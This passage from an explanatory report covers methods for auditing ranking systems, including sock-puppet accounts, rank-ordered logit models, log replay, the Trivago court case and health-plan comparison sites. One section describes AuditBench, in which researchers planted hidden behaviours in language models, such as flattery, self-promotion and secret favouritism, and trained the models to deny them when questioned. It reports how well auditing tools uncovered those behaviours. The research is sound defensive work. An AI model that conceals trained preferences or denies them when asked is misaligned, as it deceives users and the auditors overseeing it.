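Zhang also found that white patients were more likely than Black patients of similar severity to arrive by ambulance. Since the model rated ambulance arrivals as more urgent, it could favour white patients even if it did not use race. This inference is plausible but combines two separate results, and Zhang did not measure the resulting gap in urgency levels between white and Black patients.

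### Automated accounts

A site may rank results differently depending on a user's location, account details or past searches. To test this, auditors create accounts, often called sock puppets, and control what each one does. According to *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), this design gives researchers the most control over the experiment and saves them the cost of recruiting people.

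*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) shows how to separate personalisation from noise. Its data are from 2012 and 2013, so the findings are dated, but the design is still useful. To test the effect of gender, the researchers created one account each for "male", "female" and "other", and a second "female" account as a control. All four ran the same 120 queries once a day for 30 days. Any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise, so a gender effect would need to be larger than that difference.

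They removed other differences between the accounts as far as they could. All accounts searched at the same moment, because search engines constantly update their indexes. Their traffic came from neighbouring internet addresses and went to the same data centre. The accounts waited 11 minutes between queries, because an earlier search could affect the next one. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothes shop "urban outfitters" got results about its shops in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten minutes on Google and never appeared on Bing. *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces* (2020), an audit of Amazon, used a 20-minute gap based on the Google result. An auditor of a different site should measure the interval again.

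Hannák and colleagues compared lists in two ways. The Jaccard index is the number of results two lists share, divided by the number of distinct results across both. Two lists of ten that share nine results score 9/11, or 0.82. Kendall's tau measures agreement in order. It is the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In a check with two identical set-ups on Google, the average Jaccard index was 0.998, but tau was only 0.88. About three of the 45 pairs in a list of ten were therefore in opposite orders even though the set-ups were identical. Tau also gives a swap at the top the same weight as a swap at the bottom, so an auditor of a plan list should report changes in first place separately.

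Of the features the study tested, only being logged in and the internet address had a measurable effect, while age, gender and browsing history did not. The study also ran searches for 300 real users and, at the same time, ran the same searches from new accounts. After subtracting noise, 11.7 percent of Google results and 15.8 percent of Bing results differed because of personalisation. Most of the Google differences seemed to depend on location, although every search reached Google through the same internet address. Giving every account the same address therefore does not fully control for location when people have long account histories.

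An artificial account may lack the history that the site uses. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) therefore train and verify their profiles. If a site has not registered that an account belongs to an older woman, for example, finding no effect of age or gender is little evidence of how it treats older women.

### Mystery shopping

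Mystery shoppers pose as customers and record which options they are offered and in what order. They can find out what a broker with a sales quota recommends over the phone, which automated tests of a plan site cannot show.

Human testers vary in more ways than accounts do. Sandvig and colleagues point out that two people never differ in race or gender alone, and that testers who expect discrimination may subtly provoke it. If a script can change the feature being tested, such as income or current coverage, each tester can play both versions of the customer with different brokers, in random order and without knowing what the auditor expects. If the feature is the tester's own accent or age, the auditor needs several testers of each kind. If 60 calls reach only six agencies and each agency trains its own brokers, the number of independent observations is closer to six than to 60.

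Testers also take up the time of people who have not agreed to take part. Sandvig and colleagues consider this acceptable only for questions of real public importance. They describe a business professor who studied customer service in 2001 by writing to New York restaurants with a false claim of food poisoning. Owners of two dozen restaurants sued him and his university. Calls to a clinic can delay real patients, so the auditor should make no more calls than necessary for the analysis.

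Hired testers can also search websites. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes a study that used both testers and automated queries to look for price discrimination on shopping sites. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues considered paid human testers the most promising design, partly because automated queries and false accounts might break US computer-crime law. Most of the 62 audits reviewed in *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) still used automated methods, with 30 collecting results directly with scripts and 12 using automated accounts.

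### Audits by affected users

Real users have the histories that artificial accounts lack, and they can notice harms an auditor did not think to test for. In the simplest design, they report or share the results they receive. But *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) notes that such studies lack experimental control. If poorer users receive worse plan lists, for example, the cause could be their income, their location or the drugs they entered. Sandvig and colleagues add that the sample must contain enough people from each group and that memory is unreliable. Saved pages are better evidence than recollections. People with complaints may also be more likely to volunteer, so the share of volunteers who report a problem is a poor estimate of how common it is.

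In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) invited users to judge rankings against the users' own standards. They recruited 21 people through a Glasgow university's posters and mailing lists and held three two-and-a-half-hour workshops. Participants searched a copy of English Wikipedia with two ranking systems. BM25 matches keywords, and MonoT5 uses a neural network to reorder BM25's top 100 results by meaning.

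The first two tasks used the query "famous doctor". On a standard measure of relevance, where 1 is a perfect ranking, BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored 1. Participants found problems that this score does not measure. One note about MonoT5's results read, "All dead? All men? Mostly, but not all European." The third task added filters, details about each article and a button that evened out representation. Participants used these to spot patterns, but one compared filtering to putting tape over a problem that had arisen much earlier. They wanted to know where the articles came from and to be able to report or correct a bad result.

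In the fourth task, the researchers planted a false result in the ranking for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. They took a biography that normally ranked 17th and added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary, which lifted it into MonoT5's top five. They showed only those five results to make the manipulation easier to see. Participants still accepted the list at first, and became suspicious of the biography only after the facilitators prompted them several times.

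Rezk and colleagues attribute this to trust that MonoT5 had earned in the earlier tasks. The explanation is plausible, but the study cannot test it, because every group did the tasks in the same order and no group saw a planted result in BM25. The sample was also small, and most participants were connected to one university. The workshops are better evidence of what users want from a ranking than of how reliably they detect errors. An auditor could use users' concerns to draw up O'Neill's list of harms, then test for those harms with paired profiles. Auditors can also check any group of testers by planting a known error, which shows how much the testers miss.

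### Estimating what drives an order

Paired tests need a feature that the auditor can change. An outsider cannot change an insurance plan's quality or the commission it pays, and has to infer their effects from the order in which real plans appear. A common tool is the rank-ordered logit, also called the Plackett–Luce model. Each item i has a list of features, x_i, and each feature has a weight. The weighted sum, β·x_i, is the item's score. The chance that item i comes first is

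P(i first) = exp(β·x_i) / Σ_j exp(β·x_j),

where the sum covers every item on the list, including i.

*Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes a full ranking as a series of such choices, in which the first item is chosen from the whole list, the second from those that remain, and so on. The probability of the full order is the product of the probabilities at each step. Software finds the values of β that make the observed rankings most probable. A shopper who sees only the top ten plans can still use the model by treating the rest as ranked lower in an unknown order.

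When two items differ only by one unit of one feature, that feature's β is the logarithm of the odds that the item with more of it ranks higher. In an example from the manual page for *cmrologit*, a command in the Stata statistics package, personnel managers ranked invented job applicants. One year of work experience had a coefficient of 2.91, so an applicant with a year's experience had odds of exp(2.91), or about 18 to 1, of ranking above an otherwise identical applicant without experience. The estimate came from only eight rankings, and the 95 percent interval for the odds runs from about 5 to 62.

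The size of a coefficient β depends on the units of its feature. Measuring commission in units of $100 instead of $1 makes its coefficient 100 times larger, so a feature with a larger β is not necessarily more important. Randomness in the order also matters. If two sites use the same formula but one adds more random variation, its estimated coefficients will be closer to zero. β also describes how features relate to the observed rankings, and the site's code may not use those features.

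A feature that is the same for every item on a list cancels out of the formula. The shopper's age, for instance, can affect the ranking only in combination with something that differs between plans. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018) builds its scores from such combinations of a person's features and an item's. To test whether a site shows older shoppers more expensive plans, the auditor would include age multiplied by premium as a feature.

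The model also assumes that the odds of one item ranking above another do not depend on what else is on the list. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) calls this context independence. A site that allows each insurer only one plan on the first page would break the assumption, since adding one plan could push down another from the same insurer.

### Three plans, then a fourth

Suppose a comparison site offers three plans. Each plan has a quality score out of ten and a commission that the insurer pays the site for each sale.

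| Plan | Quality | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | $300 |
| B | 7 | $400 |
| C | 8 | $500 |

The site usually lists C first, then B, then A. It may be ranking only by quality, with a weight of 1 per point, or only by commission, with a weight of 1 per $100. In both cases C scores one point above B, and B one point above A, and the chances of coming first are 67 percent for C, 24 percent for B and 9 percent for A.

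Because each extra point of quality comes with another $100 of commission, the rankings depend only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same chances as 3 on quality and −2 on commission, although the second pair would mean the site penalises commission. A thousand more queries about these three plans would give a more precise estimate of the sum, but wouldn't show how it is split between quality and commission. Adding the shopper's age or location wouldn't help unless it brought a different plan onto the list.

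Now add plan D, with a quality of 9 and a commission of $200. The chances of coming first are:

| Weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 1, commission 0 | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% |
| Quality 0, commission 1 | 9% | 24% | 64% | 3% |
| Quality 0.5, commission 0.5 | 7% | 20% | 53% | 20% |

The explanations now predict different orders. The auditor can also calculate the weights. Let q be the weight on a point of quality and m the weight on $100 of commission. Plan C has one more point and $100 more than B, so its score is higher by q + m. Plan D has one more point than C but $300 less, so its score differs from C's by q − 3m. Suppose C ranks above B in 73 percent of runs and D ranks above C in 27 percent. The natural logarithms of these odds are about 1 and −1. Solving q + m = 1 and q − 3m = −1 gives q = 0.5 and m = 0.5.

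When a site returns the same order every time, as many do, the logit has no finite best estimate, because larger weights always make the observed order more probable. The package in *Modelling rankings in R* keeps its estimates of each item's strength finite by adding comparisons with a hypothetical item, but the size of those estimates then depends partly on the added comparisons. An auditor can still use D's position in one unchanging list to find a range for the ratio of the weights, provided the site uses only these two features and adds them up. If neither weight is negative, D comes first only if q is more than 3m, second if q is between m and 3m, third if q is between m/3 and m, and last if q is less than m/3.

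When there are many features, any feature may duplicate a combination of others. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for separating the effects when only a few features matter and each item also has its own appeal. The condition uses the Kruskal rank, which is the largest k such that, in any set of k features, none is a combination of the others.

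Auditors who can build the items themselves can avoid this problem by assigning features at random. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) did this to test AI shopping agents on a mock shop page with eight products. For each of 500 scenarios per product category, the researchers shuffled the positions, assigned labels such as "Sponsored" at random and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. The features were therefore not correlated with each other or with a product's underlying appeal, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each. The same approach would work for a language model that ranks written plan descriptions, but not for a live comparison site, where the auditor has to search for real plans like D, perhaps in other counties.

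### What an order leaves open

Even plan D settles the question only if nothing besides quality and commission affects the ranking. Suppose the site actually ranks by popularity, with a weight of 2 per point, and popularity tends to rise by half a point with each $100 of commission. An auditor who has no data on popularity will estimate a weight of about 1 per $100 of commission, when the true weight is zero. More queries would make this wrong answer look more certain. Several plans like D, from different insurers and with different premiums, would reduce the risk that some other feature explains D's position. The auditor can also add each suspected feature to the model and check whether the estimate for commission changes.

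Different targets can also produce the same order. One site may sort by commission and another by expected income, which is commission multiplied by the chance of a sale, and that chance may be the same for every plan. A third may use a model trained on sales from a period when its agents promoted plans with high commissions. All three could list the plans in the order C, B, A. The auditor might distinguish the third site from the others when commissions change. The first two would reorder the plans as soon as their owners entered the new figures, while the third would keep the old order until its owner retrained the model.

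The third site also shows why an effect of commission on rank does not prove intent, since nobody there need have decided to favour profitable plans. An owner can also deliberately favour its own products through criteria that look neutral. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of SABRE, a system that American Airlines owned and travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and American's staff found that they could favour the company's flights by ranking on features those flights happened to have, such as nonstop service and particular connecting points. An outside audit could have measured how nonstop service affected rank, but it would not have revealed why American chose that criterion, because passengers value nonstop service too. The evidence of intent came from the airline's president, Robert Crandall, who told Congress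 that giving American's flights preference was the competitive reason for building the system.

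## Testing a ranking from inside

An inside audit uses the owner's documents, data, logs, code or model. It can settle questions that outside searches leave open, such as whether a site ranks by commission or by something correlated with commission. However, the level of access varies, and the owner often decides it.

### What each kind of access adds

| Access | Question about the target | How the owner can limit the answer |
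|---|---|---|
| Design documents and staff incentives | What did the owner want the ranking to achieve, and what do staff get paid to achieve? | Hand over plans that engineers never built or have since changed |
| Training labels | Which quantity does the model learn to predict? | Give the label's name without its definition, or supply only a sample |
| Decision logs | What did the ranking do, and for whom? | Choose the dates, or record only the items that users saw |
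| Live experiments | How do people respond when the ranking changes? | Choose the outcome to measure and the length of the test |
| The model itself | What would the ranking do in cases that have not occurred? | Supply the model without the filters and weights used in production |

An auditor with deeper access still needs the shallower kinds. With the complete code of a care-management model, an auditor could confirm that it predicts cost, but could not tell whether the hospital wanted to save money or to help the sickest patients. To find that out, the auditor would need access to the documents and the people who wrote them.

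Label names can be misleading. A column called "conversion" might record a click, a purchase or a purchase that the customer kept for a year, so the auditor needs to see the rule that fills the column and some of the rows it produced. The auditor also can't test a ranking against data the owner never collected. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the cost score with illness only because the hospital had medical records as well as bills.

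A live experiment gives the best evidence of how people respond to a ranking. But a two-week test on an insurance site can measure only clicks and sales, while a household may need a year to find out whether its plan was a good choice. The owner's choice of test length therefore largely determines which target the experiment can examine.

### Tracing the target

An auditor traces the target from the written goal to the training label, then to the weights, and finally to the measure managers use to approve new versions. At each step, the auditor asks who made the choice and how well the new quantity tracks the one before it.

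Suppose a plan site's written goal is to help households find affordable cover that suits them. Its engineers train a model to predict whether a shopper will buy a plan during the visit, because they can see the result immediately. A manager then weights the predictions by commission, so the site ranks plans by expected income. Before approving a new version, the company tests it for two weeks and compares revenue per visit. Each choice has a practical reason, but a company with no interest in whether the plans were suitable could also weight by commission and test on revenue.

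The approval measure matters even if the label is good. Suppose the engineers retrain the model to predict whether shoppers keep their plan for a year. The current site has a retention rate of 80 percent and earns $4.00 per visit, and they build three new versions:

| Version | Shoppers who keep the plan | Revenue per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | $3.90 |
| 2 | 81% | $4.05 |
| 3 | 78% | $4.40 |

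A company that approves versions by revenue will release the third version, even though it does worse than the current site on the quantity its model predicts. If the company repeats this every month, the ranking will come to favour whatever raises revenue, although no model was trained to predict revenue.

The auditor needs records of the rejected versions of a ranking as well as the approved ones. If managers approved 18 of 20 changes that raised revenue and lowered retention, but only 2 of 20 that did the opposite, they were selecting for revenue, whatever the written goal was. Working out the target from the formula in production also helps, because the design documents may omit a rule that someone added later.

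### Replaying logged queries

With decision logs and the scoring formula, an auditor can rerun old queries with one weight set to zero. Suppose a plan site calculates

score = w × commission − yearly cost,

with w = 1. One logged query had three plans:

| Plan | Yearly cost | Commission | Score with w = 1 | Score with w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | $2,400 | $200 | −2,200 | −2,400 |
| L | $2,500 | $500 | −2,000 | −2,500 |
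| M | $2,900 | $600 | −2,300 | −2,900 |

The shopper saw L first. Without the weight on commission, K would have come first, at $100 less a year. For the whole log, the procedure is:

1. Rerun every query with the original weights and check that the results match the orders that shoppers saw. If they don't, the log or the code is incomplete.
2. Set the weight on commission to zero, change nothing else and run the queries again.
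3. Count how often first place changes, and calculate the difference in cost.

If removing the weight changes which plan is listed first in 300 of 1,000 queries, and the new first plan is $140 cheaper on average in those 300, the weight adds $42 to the average cost of the plan listed first.

Commission may also affect the ranking in other ways. The site may drop plans that pay less than a minimum commission before it calculates any scores, or use a model trained on sales that commissions had already influenced. Setting w to zero removes neither effect. To detect the filter, the auditor needs a log of all the plans the site considered, including those it did not display.

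Replay gives the new order exactly, but it can't show what shoppers would have done with it. If K never came first, the log contains no evidence of how many people would buy a plan from a list headed by K. The auditor can estimate this only if the site varied the order at random and recorded the probabilities. The usual estimate of the new sales rate is

(1/n) × Σ yᵢ × p_new(aᵢ) / p_old(aᵢ).

Here n is the number of visits, yᵢ is 1 if visitor i bought a plan and 0 otherwise, and aᵢ is the plan that visitor saw first. The two p's are the probabilities that the new and old rankings put that plan first. The formula gives more weight to visits in which the plan shown first is more likely to come first under the new ranking. It assumes that the order of the plans below first place doesn't affect sales.

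Suppose the old site put K first in a random 10 percent of 10,000 visits, and 80 of those 1,000 visitors bought a plan. The new ranking would always put K first, so each of the 80 sales counts 1/0.1 = 10 times, and the other visits add nothing to the total. The estimated purchase rate under the new ranking is 800/10,000, or 8 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. If K had come first in only 1 percent of visits, the margin would be about 5.3 points. If K had never come first, the formula would divide by zero.

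Replay also assumes that insurers would charge the same prices and pay the same commissions, but they would have less reason to pay commission once it no longer affected rank. A live experiment on 5 percent of shoppers would not show this either, because insurers would still be competing for the other 95 percent under the old ranking.

### Rankings fed by several routes

Large sites often use several searches, called routes, to pick candidates before a final model ranks them. A health plan site might have one route for popular plans and another for plans that insurers pay to promote. An auditor who switches off the promoted route must rebuild the candidate list and rank it again, because reusing the old list would test a ranking the site would never have produced.

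Even a faithful replay can miss a route's influence if the auditor switches off one route at a time. If both routes nominate the same plan, switching off either leaves the plan on the list, and each appears to have no effect. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, deal with this by testing combinations. The auditor and the owner first agree on the disputed item, the controls to test, one alternative setting for each control and the stages to rerun. A control counts as responsible if changing it reverses the outcome, possibly after changes to other controls that leave the outcome as it was. If the smallest such set of other changes has κ members, the control's degree of responsibility is

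1 / (1 + κ).

In the plan example, the auditor switches off the popular route, and the plan stays on the list. When the auditor also switches off the promoted route, the plan drops off the list. Here κ is 1, so the promoted route's responsibility is 1/2.

A route can also keep out an item that it did not retrieve. In a test on film ratings, *Mary Poppins* did not reach one user's top ten. Switching off one of the nine routes that had not retrieved the film changed nothing by itself. But after Li and colleagues switched off three other routes that had also not retrieved it, switching off this one moved the film to sixth place. The route had been supporting rival films that took up places among the 200 candidates. Because three other routes had to be switched off first, its responsibility is 1/4.

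They rebuilt the nine-route system with public data on films, beauty products and online shopping, and tried three ways of combining the routes. They examined 258,809 cases, each pairing a person with an item that person later chose. At least one control was responsible in 4 to 16 percent of cases, depending on the data and how the routes were combined. Between 93 and 99.6 percent of the responsible controls they found had no effect when switched off alone.

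These percentages depend on a broad idea of responsibility, which counts a route even if it matters only after an auditor disables three others. Such a route may have little practical importance. An auditor who wants to know whether payment affects a list could switch off every payment-related control together. That test is simpler and answers a more useful question. Testing combinations is more valuable when several teams each claim that their own part made no difference.

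The choice of controls also limits the result. Of the items that missed the top ten, 90 to 98 percent stayed out under every permitted combination of controls. The system may still have kept them out, because the final ranking model was not among the controls. Each added on-off control also doubles the number of combinations, so testing them all takes 512 runs per request with nine controls and more than a million with 20. A random search of 128 combinations per control found 71 to 94 percent of the responsible controls, so sampling may be a workable compromise. Li and colleagues reconstructed their system from a published design, and the results don't show how often these patterns occur in commercial systems.

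### The Trivago case

Trivago is a website that compares booking sites' prices for the same hotel and highlights one offer in large green type. Booking sites bid the fee they will pay Trivago each time a user clicks on their offer, and these fees are its main income. Its Australian advertising promised to help people find their ideal hotel "for the best price". The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) demanded information from the company and sued it in August 2018.

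Victor Bajanov, of the analytics firm Quantium, examined the ranking as an expert witness for the ACCC, and David Parkes, a Harvard professor, did so for Trivago. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), they received source code, simplified code, written descriptions of the software, and data for three dates in four cities. The data included offers that Trivago had filtered out, but did not mark which offers users had seen. Bajanov initially lacked some of the formula's weights, so he estimated them from the data. The experts discussed the algorithm in closed court to protect commercial secrets.

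The software scored each offer and highlighted the one with the highest score. The inputs included the room price, the fee and an adjustment to the fee called the priority modifier. Another input, "gain", estimated Trivago's revenue from showing an offer by multiplying the adjusted fee by the predicted chance of a click. A tracing audit would have found that this revenue estimate differed from the advertised goal.

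The experts disagreed about how much the fee mattered. Bajanov trained a model to predict which offers had won in the data and measured each input's contribution to the predictions. Parkes used Trivago's own formula and weights, changed the inputs and observed how the winner changed. Their estimates of relative importance across the three dates were:

| Input | Bajanov: explaining past winners | Parkes: changing the inputs |
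|---|---|---|
| Fee | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Room price | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Priority modifier | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

Both can be right. Suppose three booking sites each charge $200 for a room and bid fees of $1, $2 and $3. The site with the $3 bid wins, and only the fees explain its win because the prices are equal. But if that site raised its price to $240, it might lose. Price strongly affects the score, which is one reason serious competitors charge similar prices. When their prices are similar, price explains little about who wins. The experts agreed that each method was valid for its own question. The judge did not choose between the methods, because the fee was a very significant factor even by Parkes's measure.

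They also agreed on several simple counts that did not require estimating importance. The highlighted offer was more expensive than another offer in 66.8 percent of listings, although its price was within 1 percent of the cheapest in 63.1 percent. When it was not the cheapest, it carried a higher fee than the cheapest offer 95.9 percent of the time.

Parkes suggested that fees might indicate quality, since a booking site can afford a higher bid if its offers lead to more bookings. He compared highlighted offers with cheaper ones on features such as free cancellation and breakfast, and found statistically significant differences favouring the highlighted offers. The judge rejected the inference. The experts could not see how booking sites chose their bids, and Parkes had neither put a value on the features nor included offers that Trivago had hidden.

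Trivago also weakened its defence by leaving parts of the system unexplained. The priority modifier depended heavily on a "landing page score", which the company described as a measure of users' experience on a booking site's page. But neither expert could analyse how Trivago calculated the score, and no Trivago employee testified. The judge therefore refused to accept that the score worked as described.

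The Federal Court of Australia found that Trivago had misled consumers, and a full bench dismissed the company's appeal in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). According to the appeal judgment, a minimum bid kept some cheaper offers off the site entirely. A replay with the fee's weight set to zero would therefore not have restored them unless it also removed the minimum bid. In *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates*, the ACCC's chair said that rankings were based primarily on what booking sites would pay. This went further than the judge's finding, since by Parkes's method the offer's price mattered more than the fee.

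Two years later, in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia ordered Trivago to pay a penalty of A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had argued for no more than A$15 million. During the period in question, users had clicked about 57 million times on highlighted offers that were not the cheapest. According to The New Daily (2022), Trivago earned about A$58 million in fees from such clicks, and the judge put consumers' loss at around A$30 million. The judge also barred Trivago for five years from presenting highlighted offers as the cheapest or most attractive when they were not. The order restricts what Trivago may claim about its ranking but does not require it to stop using fees. The court could therefore judge the ranking against the goal Trivago had advertised, which it could not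 have done from the formula alone.

### Language models with planted behaviours

If a language model that ranks plan descriptions has learned in training to favour one insurer, that preference is spread across billions of parameters. The model has no separate weight on commission that an auditor could set to zero. Researchers test methods for finding such preferences by planting a behaviour in a model and asking an auditor to identify it without being told what it is.

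In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, promoting itself or secretly favouring a country. For each behaviour, the researchers trained two models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and two on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to admit the behaviour when asked, using a milder method for one model in each pair and a stronger method for the other.

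The auditor, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each test model and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The success rate rose to 58.0 percent with the most useful extra tool, which generated many varied openings and had the test model continue each one as plain text, outside the usual chat format. It was 53.2 percent with a similar tool that had the test model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Marks and colleagues had used the underlying techniques in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), but in the newer tests these techniques helped only when a second model supplied the varied prompts.

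Access to the model's internal workings helped less. For models trained on documents and given the milder training against admission, tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. For models trained on conversations, the tools made almost no difference. One tool intended to make models more honest reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditing model sometimes used a tool too little or could not infer the right answer from the evidence. A stronger auditor might therefore get more from the same access.

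Results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The plain-text tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of attempts on models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations, it gave only modest gains, which largely disappeared with the stronger training against admitting the behaviour. A commercial ranker more often learns from clicks, sales or staff ratings than from documents describing its preferences, so the highest success rates are a poor guide to how well auditing one would work.

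A commercial audit could be easier than an AuditBench one because the company may never have trained its ranker to conceal anything, and the auditor can test a suspected preference directly with paired plan descriptions. It could be harder because a real preference may be slight or appear only for certain shoppers, and may not fit into one sentence as the planted behaviours do. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the auditor would report a preference in a model that had none.

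An auditor can adapt the method by planting a known preference, such as a small bonus for one insurer, in a copy of the company's own ranker. If the tools miss it, finding nothing in the original is weak evidence that the original has no hidden preference. Suppose a ranker has a 50 percent chance of having a hidden preference, and the audit detects 58 percent of such preferences and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance of a hidden preference is still 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.50), or about 30 percent.

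### Who the auditor works for

Whoever commissions an inside audit can influence its result without falsifying any data. *Navigating Risk and Fairness in P&C Insurance with Algorithmic Auditing* (Nibbelin, 2026) describes a talk to insurance actuaries by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whose firm, ORCAA, audits algorithms for clients. Her procedure shows where this influence can enter. The parties choose an outcome and the groups to compare, and the auditor measures the gap between the groups. A regulator or other oversight body decides whether the gap is acceptable. If it is not, the company can propose factors that might justify it. If the oversight body accepts a factor, the auditor measures the gap again, taking that factor into account.

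For disability insurance, the outcomes include how often the insurer approves claims and how long the initial approvals last. O'Neil regards age, other illnesses and the type of injury as reasonable explanations for a gap, but considers credit scores probably inappropriate. Suppose an insurer approves 80 percent of claims from one group and 70 percent from another. Accounting for the type of injury reduces the gap from 10 percentage points to 6, and also accounting for credit scores reduces it to 1. Whether the insurer passes depends on whether credit scores count as a reasonable explanation, so the insurer should not be the one to decide if they do.

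An auditor who depends on the audited company for future work has a reason to accept a doubtful factor. Nibbelin also reports O'Neil's warning that reasonable analysts can reach different conclusions from the same medical data by controlling for different factors. To limit this, the auditor can commit to a method before seeing the results and publish the gap with and without each disputed factor. A contract can set the fee in advance, let the auditor choose which dates the logs cover, and guarantee publication whatever the audit finds. A stronger arrangement would have a regulator choose the auditor and charge the company for the work.

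The Trivago trial relied on opposing experts instead. Bajanov and Parkes read each other's reports, wrote a joint statement of where they agreed and disagreed, and answered questions together. During this process, it emerged that a consulting firm, Keystone Strategy, had given Parkes substantial help that his reports did not describe. The judge accepted that the opinions were Parkes's own, but said the reports should ideally have explained the firm's role. Audits outside court rarely have an opponent to ask such questions. The auditor can partly make up for this by naming everyone who worked on the audit and whoever paid them, and by listing any data or staff interviews the company refused to provide.

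## Rankings of insurance plans

People shopping for health insurance can see the same plans in different orders on a government site, a commercial comparison site and a broker's screen. In *Choice Architecture for Healthier Insurance Decisions* (2022), Dellaert, Johnson and colleagues surveyed the online exchanges where people in the 50 US states buy their own cover. In 2020, a 40-year-old with medium health needs could choose among 38 plans on average, and the sites most often showed ten on the first page. Most states' sites listed the lowest premium first by default. From 2015 on, some states, including California and Kentucky, switched to sorting by estimated total yearly spending.

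A site can also put several quantities into one score, with each term in dollars:

score = value of quality + value of fit + w × commission − expected yearly cost.

Sorting by premium keeps only part of the last term. Quality may come from star ratings or customer surveys. Fit covers things like whether the shopper's doctor is in the plan's network, which a site can use as a filter or give a dollar value. If the site deducts $800 for a missing doctor, a plan without the doctor still ranks above an otherwise equal plan that includes the doctor but costs $900 more. A filter would remove the plan without the doctor. Commission can affect the ranking through the weight w or through a rule about which plans the site lists.

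A broker who sells by phone may see such a list, but the caller hears only about the plans the broker mentions. A general AI assistant usually doesn't explicitly score plans. It writes a recommendation from its training and any web pages it retrieves, so it may leave plans out or give a different order when someone asks again.

### Why the lowest premium can cost more

A plan's yearly cost is twelve monthly premiums plus what the member pays for care. The three invented plans below pay all bills above the deductible, the amount the member must pay first. The last three columns give the yearly cost for different amounts of medical bills.

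| Plan | Monthly premium | Deductible | $1,000 of bills | $5,000 of bills | $30,000 of bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $250 | $6,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 |
| B | $400 | $1,500 | $5,800 | $6,300 | $6,300 |
| C | $500 | $500 | $6,500 | $6,500 | $6,500 |

Plan A has the lowest premium and is cheaper than B as long as the year's bills stay below $3,300. Plan C costs more than B however high or low the bills are, so no shopper who cares only about cost should buy it. Some people buy such plans anyway. Dellaert and colleagues cite a study in which employees of a large US firm paid 42 percent more than they needed to for equivalent cover.

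One shopper might have an 85 percent chance of $1,000 in bills, a 5 percent chance of $5,000 and a 10 percent chance of $30,000. On average, plan A would cost this shopper $4,700 a year and plan B $5,875. Another shopper, who has a long-term illness, might face the same three amounts with chances of 20, 60 and 20 percent. Plan A would cost this shopper $7,400 a year on average and plan B $6,200, so a site that sorts by premium would rank plan A first even though it costs this shopper $1,200 a year more on average.

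A site that estimates total cost can still rank plans in the wrong order. The first shopper's bills average $4,100. If the site uses only that average, it calculates a cost of $7,100 for plan A and $6,300 for plan B and puts B first, although A is $1,175 cheaper on average. This happens because the deductible limits what the shopper pays in a very bad year, and a calculation based on the average bill misses that effect. The site has to calculate the cost for each kind of year and then average the results. An auditor can test for this error with a profile that combines low everyday bills with a small chance of a very large one.

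Even a correct average does not show the risk of a very high bill. Under Plan A, the first shopper has a 15 percent chance of paying $8,000 or more, and some people would pay more each year to avoid that risk. Dellaert and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of people who bought low-premium plans and then went without care because they could not afford their share of the bill.

### What the order and the first page do to choices

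In 2010, a Dutch insurance broker redesigned its comparison site. The old version listed plans by premium, ten to a page. The new one ranked them by price and quality and showed three first, with the rest a click away. Dellaert and colleagues found that the share of buyers who chose the first plan rose from 47.7 percent, in data covering 8,581 visits, to 60.7 percent, in data covering 34,677. Buyers would also have moved towards the first plan if the site had put its most profitable one there, so the rise does not by itself show that they chose better, though the site's managers took it as a sign that they did. Other things also changed that year, including the plans and the advertising.

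The researchers therefore ran experiments in which they knew the right answer. They told US adults how much care a family would use, asked them to find the plan with the lowest total cost and paid a bonus of up to $4 for getting close. The plans were 40 real ones from a US exchange. One experiment, which analysed 1,297 people, compared a perfect order with a random one. Another, which analysed 946, compared sorting by premium with sorting by predicted spending. The researchers added errors to the predictions to make them realistic. The table gives the average yearly overpayment compared with the cheapest plan.

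| Order | Correlation with the ideal order | Three plans first | Ten plans first | All 40 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | $745 | $1,266 | $1,627 |
| Predicted spending | 0.70 | $799 | $1,215 | not tested |
| Premium | 0.48 | $2,649 | $2,697 | not tested |
| Random | 0 | $4,006 | $4,681 | $4,174 |

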